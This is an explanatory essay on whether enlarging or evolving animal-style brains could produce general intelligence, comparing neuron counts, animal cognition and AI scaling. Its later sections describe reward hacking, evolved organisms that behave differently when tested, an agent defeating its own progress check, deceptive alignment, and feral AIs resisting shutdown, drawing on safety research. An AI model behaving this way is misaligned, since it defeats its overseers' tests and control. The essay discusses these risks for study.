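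*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that humans have the ratio of cortical neurons to other neurons expected of a primate, and that some primates have a higher one. It concludes that the human brain is remarkable among primates only for its total number of neurons. Our ancestors may have been able to feed that many neurons because they got past an energy limit that still holds back other apes. Herculano-Houzel thinks they did it by cooking, which gets more energy out of the same food.

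The estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the data can't justify this figure and that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. At the bottom of that range, humans would have only about twice as many neurons as chimpanzees and would fit the primate pattern less well.

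A bigger problem with using these counts to explain intelligence is that grinding up a brain destroys its wiring. The method can show that a human brain has the number of cells expected for a large primate, but not whether those cells were connected as they are in other primates.

### How much could have changed in six million years?

In the 6 million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in volume. People who think brain size is what matters argue that this was too little time to evolve a new kind of brain but enough to enlarge an existing one. Enlarging the cortex may not require many mutations. In 2020, researchers put ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in the human lineage, into marmoset fetuses, and their cortex grew larger and more folded.

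But a few mutations might also change a brain's wiring. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects regions we use for language, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. So the shortage of time is a good argument against a wholly new organ of thought, but a weak one against new connections between existing parts.

*Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes human brain evolution as a set of nested cycles that reinforced one another, some within the individual and others across generations, and casts doubt on there being a single cause. For instance, a bigger brain might help an animal find better food, which would then feed a bigger brain. If that is right, size was part of the cause, but adding neurons to an animal and changing nothing else might achieve very little.

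### Elephants, whales and ravens

*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) suggested that our abilities might simply reflect our having the most neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) then found that an African elephant has three times as many as we do. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The paper suggests that this may be related to specialised senses and movements. The elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours, so those who think size explains intelligence now usually count the cortex alone.

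Whales pose a problem for this. In 2014, a Danish-led team estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure. Herculano-Houzel expects the real number to be far lower. The team used a different method from hers, counting cells in thin slices and extrapolating to the whole cortex, which can give very inaccurate totals. Even for humans, *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies of the cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons.

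Within each of those studies, the number of neurons varied between individuals by 100% or more. The lowest human count was 7.2 billion, barely above the estimates for a chimpanzee. Some of that variation must be measurement error, but it seems unlikely that a particular number of cortical neurons separates ape from human intelligence.

Ravens have about 2.2 billion neurons, a third as many as macaques, yet they do about as well as apes on some tests of planning and tool use. Their neurons are small and tightly packed, which explains how that many fit into such a small head, but not how ravens do so well with so few.

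In *Andrej Karpathy*, a 2025 interview with the AI researcher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relays an explanation from the writer Gwern Branwen and Carl Shulman. They think that birds and primates both evolved a type of brain that improves with size, but that a bird with a much bigger brain would be too heavy to fly. Our ancestors lived in a way that rewarded each small increase in intelligence. They had hands that could use tools, and cooking did some of the work of digestion. Karpathy adds that even a clever dolphin would find it hard to make fire.

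These explanations are plausible, but they weaken the case for simply enlarging an animal's brain. If they are right, brains become more intelligent over generations only if the animal's body and surroundings make extra thinking worthwhile. Someone enlarging a simulated mouse's brain would need to supply those conditions too.

### Comparing apes with children

Chimpanzees do about as well as small children on some tests. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause and effect, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying someone's solution or understanding a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%.

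A child of that age already has nearly all its neurons, perhaps three times as many as a chimpanzee. If more neurons directly made an animal better at everything, the children should have beaten the apes on the physical tasks too. But the children were much less mature than many of the apes, and the advantage of a large brain may appear only after years of learning. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because the experimenters were human.

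The difference in social learning matters because people build on what others have worked out. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage was harder than the last and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. Children aged three and four had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached it. The children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees hardly ever did.

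An animal doesn't need a large brain to copy a skill it could not have invented. In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues found that some bumblebees, which have fewer than a million neurons, could learn a two-step puzzle from a trained bee, although no bee solved it alone. Humans seem to be special in that we copy such skills constantly, with almost any kind of skill, and have done so for thousands of generations.

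The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of Arctic seal hunting. No individual could work out from first principles how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so each generation copies its elders and makes small improvements. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel also mentions the AI researcher Quintin Pope's argument that people seem to have had brains like ours 60,000 years ago but began farming only about 10,000 years ago. For most of the time between, people achieved much less with the same brains because they had not yet accumulated the knowledge.

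Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because apes raised among humans don't develop human intelligence. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around people and learned to communicate with symbols, responded correctly to 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, while a two-year-old girl managed 66%. Kanzi never went far beyond that level, as children soon do. His brain must have lacked something, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it was neurons, a particular kind of wiring or a longer childhood to learn in, because humans differ from bonobos in all three.

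### Enlarging a mouse on paper

A mouse-sized model would need about 1,230 times as many neurons to have as many as a human brain. In the table, we assume 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 operations per second for each connection.

| Quantity | Mouse-sized model | Human-sized model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 7 × 10⁷ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1,230 |
| Connections | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 1,230 |
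| Operations per second | 7 × 10¹² | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1,230 |
| Time to grow up | 8 weeks | 20 years | 130 |
| Operations while growing up | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 160,000 |

The increase in connections depends on whether each neuron keeps the same number of connections or stays connected to the same fraction of the other neurons. Keeping the fraction constant would multiply the number of connections by 1,230 squared, or about 1.5 million. The result would be 10¹⁷ connections, a thousand times as many as a human brain has, so keeping the number per neuron constant is much closer to what brains do.

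The total in the last row is only about 1% of the largest published estimate for an AI training run as of September 2025. Simulating neurons with realistic electrical behaviour, at 1.2 million operations a second each, would increase that share to about 13%. Computing power is therefore probably not the main obstacle to raising one enlarged mouse, though a project would need to raise many while working out how to do it.

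Builders scaling a mouse brain from 70 million neurons to 86 billion would have to decide where to add the new ones. If they enlarged every part equally, the model would have enormous regions for whiskers and smell but none suited to speech. The rules that wire the smaller brain may also fail in the larger one. If each neuron excites the others slightly too much, activity could spread through the whole network like a seizure, and if it excites them too little, signals could die out before reaching distant regions. The builders would have to adjust the rules, which requires understanding them. They would also have to decide whether the model should keep a mouse's paws and voice, which are of little use for making tools or talking.

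Above all, the calculation leaves out what the larger brain would learn from. The steady improvement of language models is the other main evidence for size, but those models have grown along with their training data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to their errors:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of pieces of text in its training data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks only as the data grow. A later reanalysis corrected the constants but kept the form of the equation.

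For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion pieces of text, the formula gives an error of 2.58. Making the model 1,230 times larger without adding text reduces the error to 2.26. Also increasing the text by the same factor reduces it to 1.79. Nobody knows whether brains follow a similar formula, but this one shows how too little data can limit what a large network learns.

The content of the data also matters. Larger language models improved at mathematics partly because people had written a great deal of mathematics for them to learn from. A mouse's surroundings contain none, so a mouse with a much larger brain, living an ordinary mouse's life, might only become extremely good at the things mice already do.

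### Does ability follow training computation?

In a more ambitious version of the case for size, what a brain or an artificial network can do depends mainly on the total computation it has used for learning. This total is P = C × T, where C is the computation per second and T is the learning time. For a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each performing 100 operations per second for a billion seconds (about 30 years), P is 10²⁵ operations.

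Similar estimates give about 10¹⁷ for a honeybee, 2 × 10²¹ for a cat and 2 × 10²² for a raven. The language model GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³. This ordering looks reasonable. The claim could also explain why the pilot whale isn't generally intelligent despite having a larger cortex than ours, since it grows up faster than we do and so has less time to train that cortex.

But the inputs are uncertain. Although neurons can fire 100 times a second, they average about one, and using the average would lower the total for the human brain a hundredfold. There is also no common test for comparing the intelligence of GPT-3 with that of a raven, so it is easy to choose a ranking that fits the totals.

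The formula also leaves out what evolution has already built in. Karpathy points out that a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born, when it has learned almost nothing. A system can also use a lot of computation without gaining much general ability. AlphaGo used about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, which puts it between a lizard and a cat, but it could only play Go. By 2022, computers mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum had used roughly 5,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, and they had learned nothing.

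Defenders can fairly reply that the rule applies only to systems that learn efficiently and train on a wide range of tasks. But that makes the claim much weaker. It becomes the claim that more computation helps once someone has found a good design and good training data, which the builder of an enlarged mouse brain would lack.

Recent language models are also hard to fit to the rule. The largest training run mentioned above used about 50 times the human total, so if P determined general ability, the resulting model should outperform humans at nearly everything. Language models have surpassed humans in some kinds of intellectual work but lag behind animals in controlling a body, and a single number can't describe that combination.

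### Squirrels, cats and ghosts

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers pay too much attention to what makes humans special. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he said of understanding human intelligence, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there." He called language "a small veneer on the surface". When Patel raised Henrich's account of culture, Sutton agreed with it but described culture as a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction.

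Sutton argues that animals learn from the consequences of what they do. A squirrel tries a jump, sees what happens and adjusts, without anyone showing it the correct movements. Language models learn mostly from text people wrote, and he says this teaches them to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He also objects that their weights stop changing once they are in use.

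By 2026, Sutton gave culture slightly more weight. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he still described the difference between humans and other animals as one of degree, but said that society, culture and language give us big advantages. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton says the field still has no good way for an agent to learn a model of the world and plan with it. Javed adds that the agent should discover its own abstractions, which is a higher standard than Dreamer or V-JEPA 2 had to meet.

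Patel later paraphrased the squirrel remark as a claim that getting to a squirrel would be most of the way to general AI, but building a squirrel is different from understanding one. If we understood how a squirrel learns, we could design a larger learner with a different body and different goals. If we copied a squirrel's brain without understanding it, we would have little idea how to improve the copy. Sutton says animals inspire his work but don't constrain it.

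LeCun would aim for animal-level AI first for a similar reason. He has often argued that AI should reach the level of a cat before people expect it to reach ours, because a cat understands the physical world well enough to plan its actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. Like Sutton, he wants to give AI the abilities of animals without copying and enlarging their brains, so neither man's view gives much support to literally scaling up an animal brain.

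Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving work, thinks the comparison with animals is misleading. "We're not building animals," he told Patel. "We're building ghosts or spirits". He means digital systems that imitate people by learning from what people have put on the internet. Evolution gives animals a great deal before they start to learn, and Karpathy doesn't know how to run evolution. He calls pretraining on internet text "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system the starting point that other kinds of learning need. He would still like to make these systems more animal-like over time.

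His own experience supports this order. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on training an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had very little to learn from. Later computer-using agents started from language models, whose training had already taught them what web pages are for.

Language models have since done a lot of expert work without any machine first acquiring the all-round competence of a squirrel. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could solve most of the tasks on a demanding coding benchmark. We would expect this from Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is often easier to make computers do things that people consider advanced than to make them see and move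 as well as an animal.

Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case. Its rules are known, so a system can plan with them and check the result, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions will do. Coding is similar to mathematics, because a system can run and test a program. Success in these fields therefore doesn't show that a language model could cope with everything a squirrel can.

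Language models count heavily against the idea that a machine must go through an animal stage before it can do human intellectual work, because they skipped that stage by learning from human writing. Sutton expects this approach to reach a limit, since the internet is finite and the world is far larger. He thinks agents that learn from their own experience will eventually overtake systems built on human knowledge. If they did so without starting from human text, that would be good evidence for building animal-level intelligence first.

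## What goals an evolved system ends up with

People who run an evolutionary search decide what to score, but they don't write the goals of the resulting system. Those goals can go wrong in two ways. One is specification gaming, where a candidate scores well without doing what its designer wanted. The other is that the system's inner goal, meaning what it actually pursues, can differ from what was scored. This can happen even when the score measures exactly the right thing, as long as pursuing the other goal also led to high scores during the search.

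### Scoring well without doing the job

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. Lehman and colleagues think a badly specified score is probably the most common source of such surprises.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. He then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some of the new creatures did almost ten times better. Each had a heavy head on a long pole, and it kicked its foot off the ground and toppled over without jumping, so that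 the foot swung high while the head fell.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to a program and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, the program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and it and others in the population then received full marks.

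Charles Ofria, who also worked on the Avida experiments, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, without letting them evolve to reproduce faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

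Ofria changed the test inputs to match those the organisms normally received, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Now the organisms only sometimes, at random, performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster than its parent. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates in the main population and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

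None of these organisms could have known about the test. Selection deleted those that revealed their speed and kept those that didn't, and that was enough to produce behaviour that looks like deception. The same could happen with any safety test that a search applies to its candidates, because the search then also selects for passing the test.

The collection can't show how often this happens, since its organisers asked for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions. But published research probably understates the problem. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that experimenters usually treat a cheat as their own mistake, correct the scoring and report only the final version. The problem persists in systems that use language models. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check on its own progress.

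### Five safety problems in evolved systems

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues identified five problems for machine learning, including specification gaming, which they called reward hacking. Lehman applies all five to evolved systems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | How it arises in an evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase on its way to some dirt | The score covers the task but leaves out other things people care about |
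| Reward hacking | Make new messes so that it can clean them up | The score fails to capture the task itself |
| Scalable oversight | Hide dirt under a rug, because a person only glances at the room | Judging every candidate carefully takes too much work, so the search relies on a cheaper measure |
| Safe exploration | Break a vase before it has learned not to | A mutation can turn a safe controller into a dangerous one |
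| Distributional shift | Behave badly in an unfamiliar building | Experimenters often test candidates only in the situations they evolved in |

Most research on evolved robots avoids these problems by using very bare simulations. A robot can't break a vase in a world that contains only walls and a light switch, so success there is poor evidence that the robot would be safe in an office.

Lehman thinks that letting people choose which candidates breed could help with nearly all five, because people notice things that a fixed score leaves out. But they tire of judging long before a large search is finished. A model trained to imitate their choices could do some of the judging, though evolution might then produce candidates that the model favors and people would reject.

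He also suggests that evolution's tendency to produce variety could be useful for safety, for example by generating unusual situations for testing other systems. Nilsen (2021), in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, tested a related idea by comparing four evolutionary algorithms in two small simulated worlds where an agent could interfere with its own reward or with the information the reward depends on. The algorithms that searched for varied behaviour were better at finding safe solutions and keeping them in the population, but the opportunity to tamper could still slow down learning of the intended behaviour. A varied population helps only if someone can tell which of its members are safe.

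### How a good score can produce the wrong goal

The standard account of inner goals is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes a thing's purpose from its goal. A system has a goal in this sense if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well by some standard represented inside it. A bottle cap has a purpose, which is to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal, because its designer did all the searching for a shape that would work.

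The *base objective* is the score that a search or training process uses to select systems. If a selected system has its own standard for choosing what to do, that standard is its *mesa-objective*, or inner goal. The process selects systems only by their behaviour, so it can't distinguish between inner goals that lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward whenever it reaches a door. If every door is red, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get the same rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent that looks for red things will still navigate skilfully, but it will head for the furniture instead of the doors its designers wanted it to find.

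This was a thought experiment in 2019, but Lauro Langosco and colleagues later produced a real example. They used gradient-based reinforcement learning to train an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. So inner goals are a problem for gradient-trained systems as well as evolved ones.

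Not every evolved system will have an inner goal. A plant gets by on fixed responses. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when selection should favour a system that plans for itself. They measure the work of searching in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose the outer search can do P bits of work, and the world contains N kinds of situation that each require different behaviour. Building a system that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) bits. The outer search divides the rest among the N situations, so the total for each situation is

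(P − f(x))/N + x.

As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². In a world with 10 kinds of situation, the best value of x is 5, which raises the total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. In a world with 200, the best value is 100, which doubles the total from 50 to 100. The model is very crude, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that the varied worlds people want for evolving general intelligence are also the most likely to produce systems with inner goals.

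They also explain why those goals would tend to be substitutes for the score. If a child cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain doesn't need this calculation. Caring about genes would also require a more complicated genome, because early humans couldn't learn about DNA from their senses and would have had to be born with a model of it. They could sense pain and the taste of food directly.

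### What happens when evolution writes the reward

In reinforcement learning, an engineer usually supplies the reward. Nature provides no reward function for animals, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so evolution must have given them preferences of some kind. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that learning can help an animal only if it has an inborn way to judge what is good for it, and that this judgement has to evolve along with the behaviour it judges.

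In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated organisms whose goals evolved. Each organism inherited the starting weights of two neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that evaluated its situation. During its life, it learned to take actions that led to better evaluations. The only feedback on the evaluations themselves was whether organisms that had them survived and reproduced. Populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to last to the end of the simulation than those that did only one. Evolution can therefore give learners goals that are good enough for them to survive, but this result doesn't show how closely those goals match fitness.

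Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compared rewards with fitness directly. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one lifetime to the next, so the agent had to learn where to go. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

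The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. They used exhaustive search rather than evolution, although others have since had promising early results evolving rewards for the same world. The reward function that led to the highest fitness was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

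When the agent is hungry, also being thirsty lowers its reward by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness had a similar penalty. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, and 0.04 worked best. Agents with a much larger thirst penalty spent more of their lives not thirsty but didn't reach a high fitness.

An agent rewarded only for eating must learn that a drink now will make meals possible many steps later. The thirst penalty gives it this information from the start. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that a limited agent can serve its designer's goals better by pursuing different goals of its own. In another experiment from the same research programme, described in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019), food was hidden in boxes. The best rewards encouraged agents to open boxes as well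 as find food, so an observer might have called the agents curious.

The researchers checked every reward function on their list, and the one that produced the highest fitness was not fitness itself. The gap between reward and fitness therefore did not come from a poor search, and more selection in the same world would not remove the thirst penalty. If someone took away all the food, the agent would still have a reason to find water, even though drinking could no longer improve its fitness. However, this experiment tested only one simple learning method, and a better learner might need less help from its reward.

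In the bottom row of the table, the agent oddly gets more reward for being thirsty than for not being thirsty. Singh and colleagues leave those cases out of their analysis of thirst because they occurred so rarely, and that rarity also gives selection little chance to correct a strange preference about them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) reports a similar result from a simulation where rewards evolved through births and deaths. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. If this holds more widely, an evolved system's goals will be least predictable in situations that were rare or unimportant while it evolved. Its designers will also find those situations hard to test.

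### Sweeteners and contraceptives

Evolution has produced only one general intelligence, ours, and many people use it to predict what will happen with AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to behave well doesn't determine what it will want. Our ancestors' taste for sweet things led them to high-energy food, but people now make sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would have been very hard to predict from our ancestors' diet, and they expect a powerful AI's preferences to be just as hard to predict from its training.

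Contraception is a stronger example, because people who use it often know that evolution favoured having descendants and don't care. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its designers were selecting for and still want something else.

But we shouldn't overstate how badly humans have done by evolution's standard. There are over eight billion of us, and selection has had only two or three generations to respond to the contraceptive pill, which became available in 1960. Still, people in more than half of the world's countries now have too few children to replace themselves. Hubinger and colleagues use the same comparison but call it only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist.

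The AI researcher Quintin Pope challenged the analogy in essays published in 2022 and 2023. He argues that evolution shaped people's behaviour only indirectly, through a genome that sets up the brain's learning rules and reward circuits. Each person's values then develop through learning during their life. Training an AI by gradient descent directly changes the network that produces the behaviour. Pope, like Byrnes, therefore compares training with a person's lifetime of learning rather than with evolution.

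On Pope's account, people acquire a taste for ice cream through ordinary learning from a reward, not by abandoning a goal they were trained on. They don't crave it before they have eaten anything like it. They eat some, it activates their reward circuits, and they learn to want more. AI developers control the rewards, so they can avoid rewarding the AI's equivalent of ice cream.

Pope's reply is fairly convincing for gradient-trained systems. It fits with Hubinger and colleagues' point that gradient descent sets each weight in a network directly, while evolution can pass on only what fits in DNA. Direct training can still produce the wrong goal, as it did for the agent in the coin game, but developers can at least see and change the rewards they give.

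The reply is much weaker for a system that has evolved. If someone built Clune's AI-generating algorithm with evolution as the outer loop, selection would shape the learning rule, and perhaps the reward, while each candidate's values would develop during its own run. The same arrangement produced human values. Nobody could follow Pope's advice to leave ice cream out of the rewards, because nobody would have written them, and people might not be able to read them.

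How far this applies depends on what evolves. When Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to tune a language model, they changed its weights directly and scored its answers. The search had no separate genome and evolved no reward circuits, so Pope's argument applies to it almost as well as to gradient descent. The analogy with human evolution is closest for the most ambitious version of the evolutionary proposal, where the search must also find the learner.

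An engineer would also have options that natural selection lacked. One is to write the reward by hand and evolve everything else, though the experiment with food and water suggests that this could make the system less capable. Another is to vary the training worlds, for example by putting blue doors in some of the mazes, so that substitutes for the intended goal stop working. Our ancestors, by contrast, never had to choose between sugar and sucralose. Varying the worlds only rules out the substitutes that the engineer thinks of.

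### Breeding and natural selection

The goals that evolve also depend on what does the selecting. Lehman and colleagues compare a fitness function to a horse breeder, who decides which animals reproduce. An ecology such as the one Bejjani and colleagues built has no breeder, and whatever copies itself persists. A breeder can favour obedience to people, but without one, obedience spreads only if it helps the agents reproduce. A drive to stay alive and gather resources is useful in nearly any environment.

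The best goals for an agent in such an ecology also keep changing. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward as aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises fitness. It notes that evolution aligns rewards only slowly, and that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour affects the fitness of others. A preference that increased the fitness of an agent's ancestors may therefore stop doing so because its neighbours have changed.

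Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this kind of selection could act on all advanced AI, including systems nobody set out to evolve. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more copies than others, and that the copies resemble the originals. Hendrycks thinks competing AI systems will meet all three conditions, because companies will keep, copy and build on the most successful ones. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour over helping other species. Altruism can evolve between relatives or between partners who can repay each other, but he doubts that either kind would protect people from far more capable AIs.

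*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, even if the AI has no selfish motives. Its examples include an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand, which those people might welcome. This definition makes the argument easier to defend, but selection for "selfish" AI then doesn't by itself imply that AIs will want power.

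Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet the three conditions but think these are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as Darwinian to different degrees. In the most Darwinian cases, small random changes accumulate in separate family lines. AI developers, by contrast, copy ideas from competing systems, replace whole designs at once and choose changes because they expect them to work. The more the process is directed by intelligent planning, the less reason there is to expect the results of blind natural selection.

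Boudry and Friederich suggest domestication as a better comparison. Domestic animals also compete to reproduce, but people choose which ones breed and can favour docility and a lack of aggression. From 1959, for example, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues bred farmed foxes for tameness, and within a few generations some of the pups wagged their tails at people. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition between companies needn't work like blind selection, because customers and developers still choose what they want. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which are also risky.

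Competition doesn't automatically produce aggression, but a breeder can produce it by accident. If farmers keep hens in groups and breed from the best individual layers, they may be choosing the birds that bully their cage-mates. In 1996, the geneticist William Muir reported the results of selecting hens by how well their whole group did. In the crowded cages, the annual death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to about 9% in the fourth. Both methods breed for eggs, but only Muir's score includes the harm a hen does to others. A market has the same weakness as individual selection if customers judge an AI by what it does for them and don't see the harm it does elsewhere.

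Domestication also depends on the breeder being able to observe the trait. Belyaev's team could see whether a fox bit an outstretched hand. When Ofria selected against fast reproduction, he got organisms that reproduced slowly only when he was measuring them. Breeding a capable AI for docility could similarly produce one that is docile only during tests, if it can tell a test from normal use. In the worst case, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, a system understands what its trainers want and does it only because this helps it reach a different goal later.

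Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs went "feral", reproducing without human supervision, selection would favour the systems best at staying alive and eliminating competitors. Those systems would resist attempts to reprogram them or switch them off. Boudry and Friederich set aside a separate argument, that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. That argument applies even to a perfectly domesticated system, if it plans well enough.

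For the evolutionary proposal, this creates a conflict between avoiding a flawed fitness function and keeping control. Researchers who remove the fitness function, in the hope that intelligence will emerge from competition to survive, no longer have to define intelligence, but they also give up the breeder's influence over goals. In this sense their agents are feral from the start, although confined to a simulation. Researchers could start selecting for docility once the agents became intelligent, but by then the agents might be able to recognise the test. Lehman considers it an open question whether the safety methods people are developing for ordinary machine learning would work on agents evolved this way.

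## Drives and social instincts in animal-style systems

A model copied from a whole animal would have the animal's evolved goals, such as finding food and avoiding pain. Its builders could study those goals in the living animal before running the model. A model that copies only the way an animal learns has no such goals until someone writes a reward for it.

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that people will create general intelligence by evolving it, has written at length about the second case. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post of a series, he defines "brain-like AGI" as software that uses the main ingredients of human intelligence, whether its programmers found them by studying the brain or reinvented them. Unlike an emulation, it need not contain anything resembling a neuron. He expects it to have "radically nonhuman motivations" by default.

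### A learner with a built-in teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, the Learning Subsystem, includes the whole cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the striatum and the cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. He says it "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless at first and become useful only as experience changes it. A blank flash drive also learns from scratch in this sense.

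The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the reflexes and drives that the genome specifies. It makes pain unpleasant, makes food pleasant when an animal is hungry, and contains the sequence of muscle movements for vomiting. It also processes some sensory input itself. The superior colliculus, a region of the brainstem, responds to movement, threats and faces before the cortex has learned to recognize faces.

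The learning part still needs a structure and learning rules, and the steering part determines what it learns, so this is not a blank-slate theory. Byrnes compares the steering part to the code in a chess program that checks for checkmate. That code never learns, but if it rewarded losing, the program would become very good at losing. An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses the same idea to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

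### How a reflex can teach a dislike

The genome can specify a reaction to pain, but it can't list everything that a person will need to avoid. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors fill the gap. Each one belongs to the learning part and learns to predict one reaction of the steering part. Suppose a wasp stings a child:

1. The brainstem makes the child flinch and sends out a negative reward. Neither response has to be learned.
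2. A Thought Assessor that predicts flinching receives signals from whatever patterns were active just before the sting, such as a buzz, yellow stripes and the kitchen.
3. The child is often in the kitchen without getting hurt, so that connection weakens. The connections from the buzz and the stripes grow stronger.
4. The next time a wasp appears, the assessor predicts a flinch before there is any sting. The steering part reacts to the prediction, and the sight of the wasp now feels bad.
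5. Later, the thought of a picnic beside the bins brings wasps to mind, and the child drops the plan.

Step 3 can use a very simple learning rule. If p is the predicted strength of the reaction and r is its actual strength, each experience changes p by α(r − p), where α sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.3 and r = 1 for a sting, three stings raise p from 0 to 0.66.

Byrnes thinks social feelings develop in a similar way. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires may feel ashamed, although no gene could encode the concept of a scientist or a colleague. On his account, assessors that first responded to simple childhood situations came to respond to these learned concepts. He suggests the brain has hundreds or thousands of assessors, for reactions such as crying, laughing and getting goosebumps.

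### What neuroscientists dispute

Many experiments have found that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, much as in the formula above. The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is much less certain.

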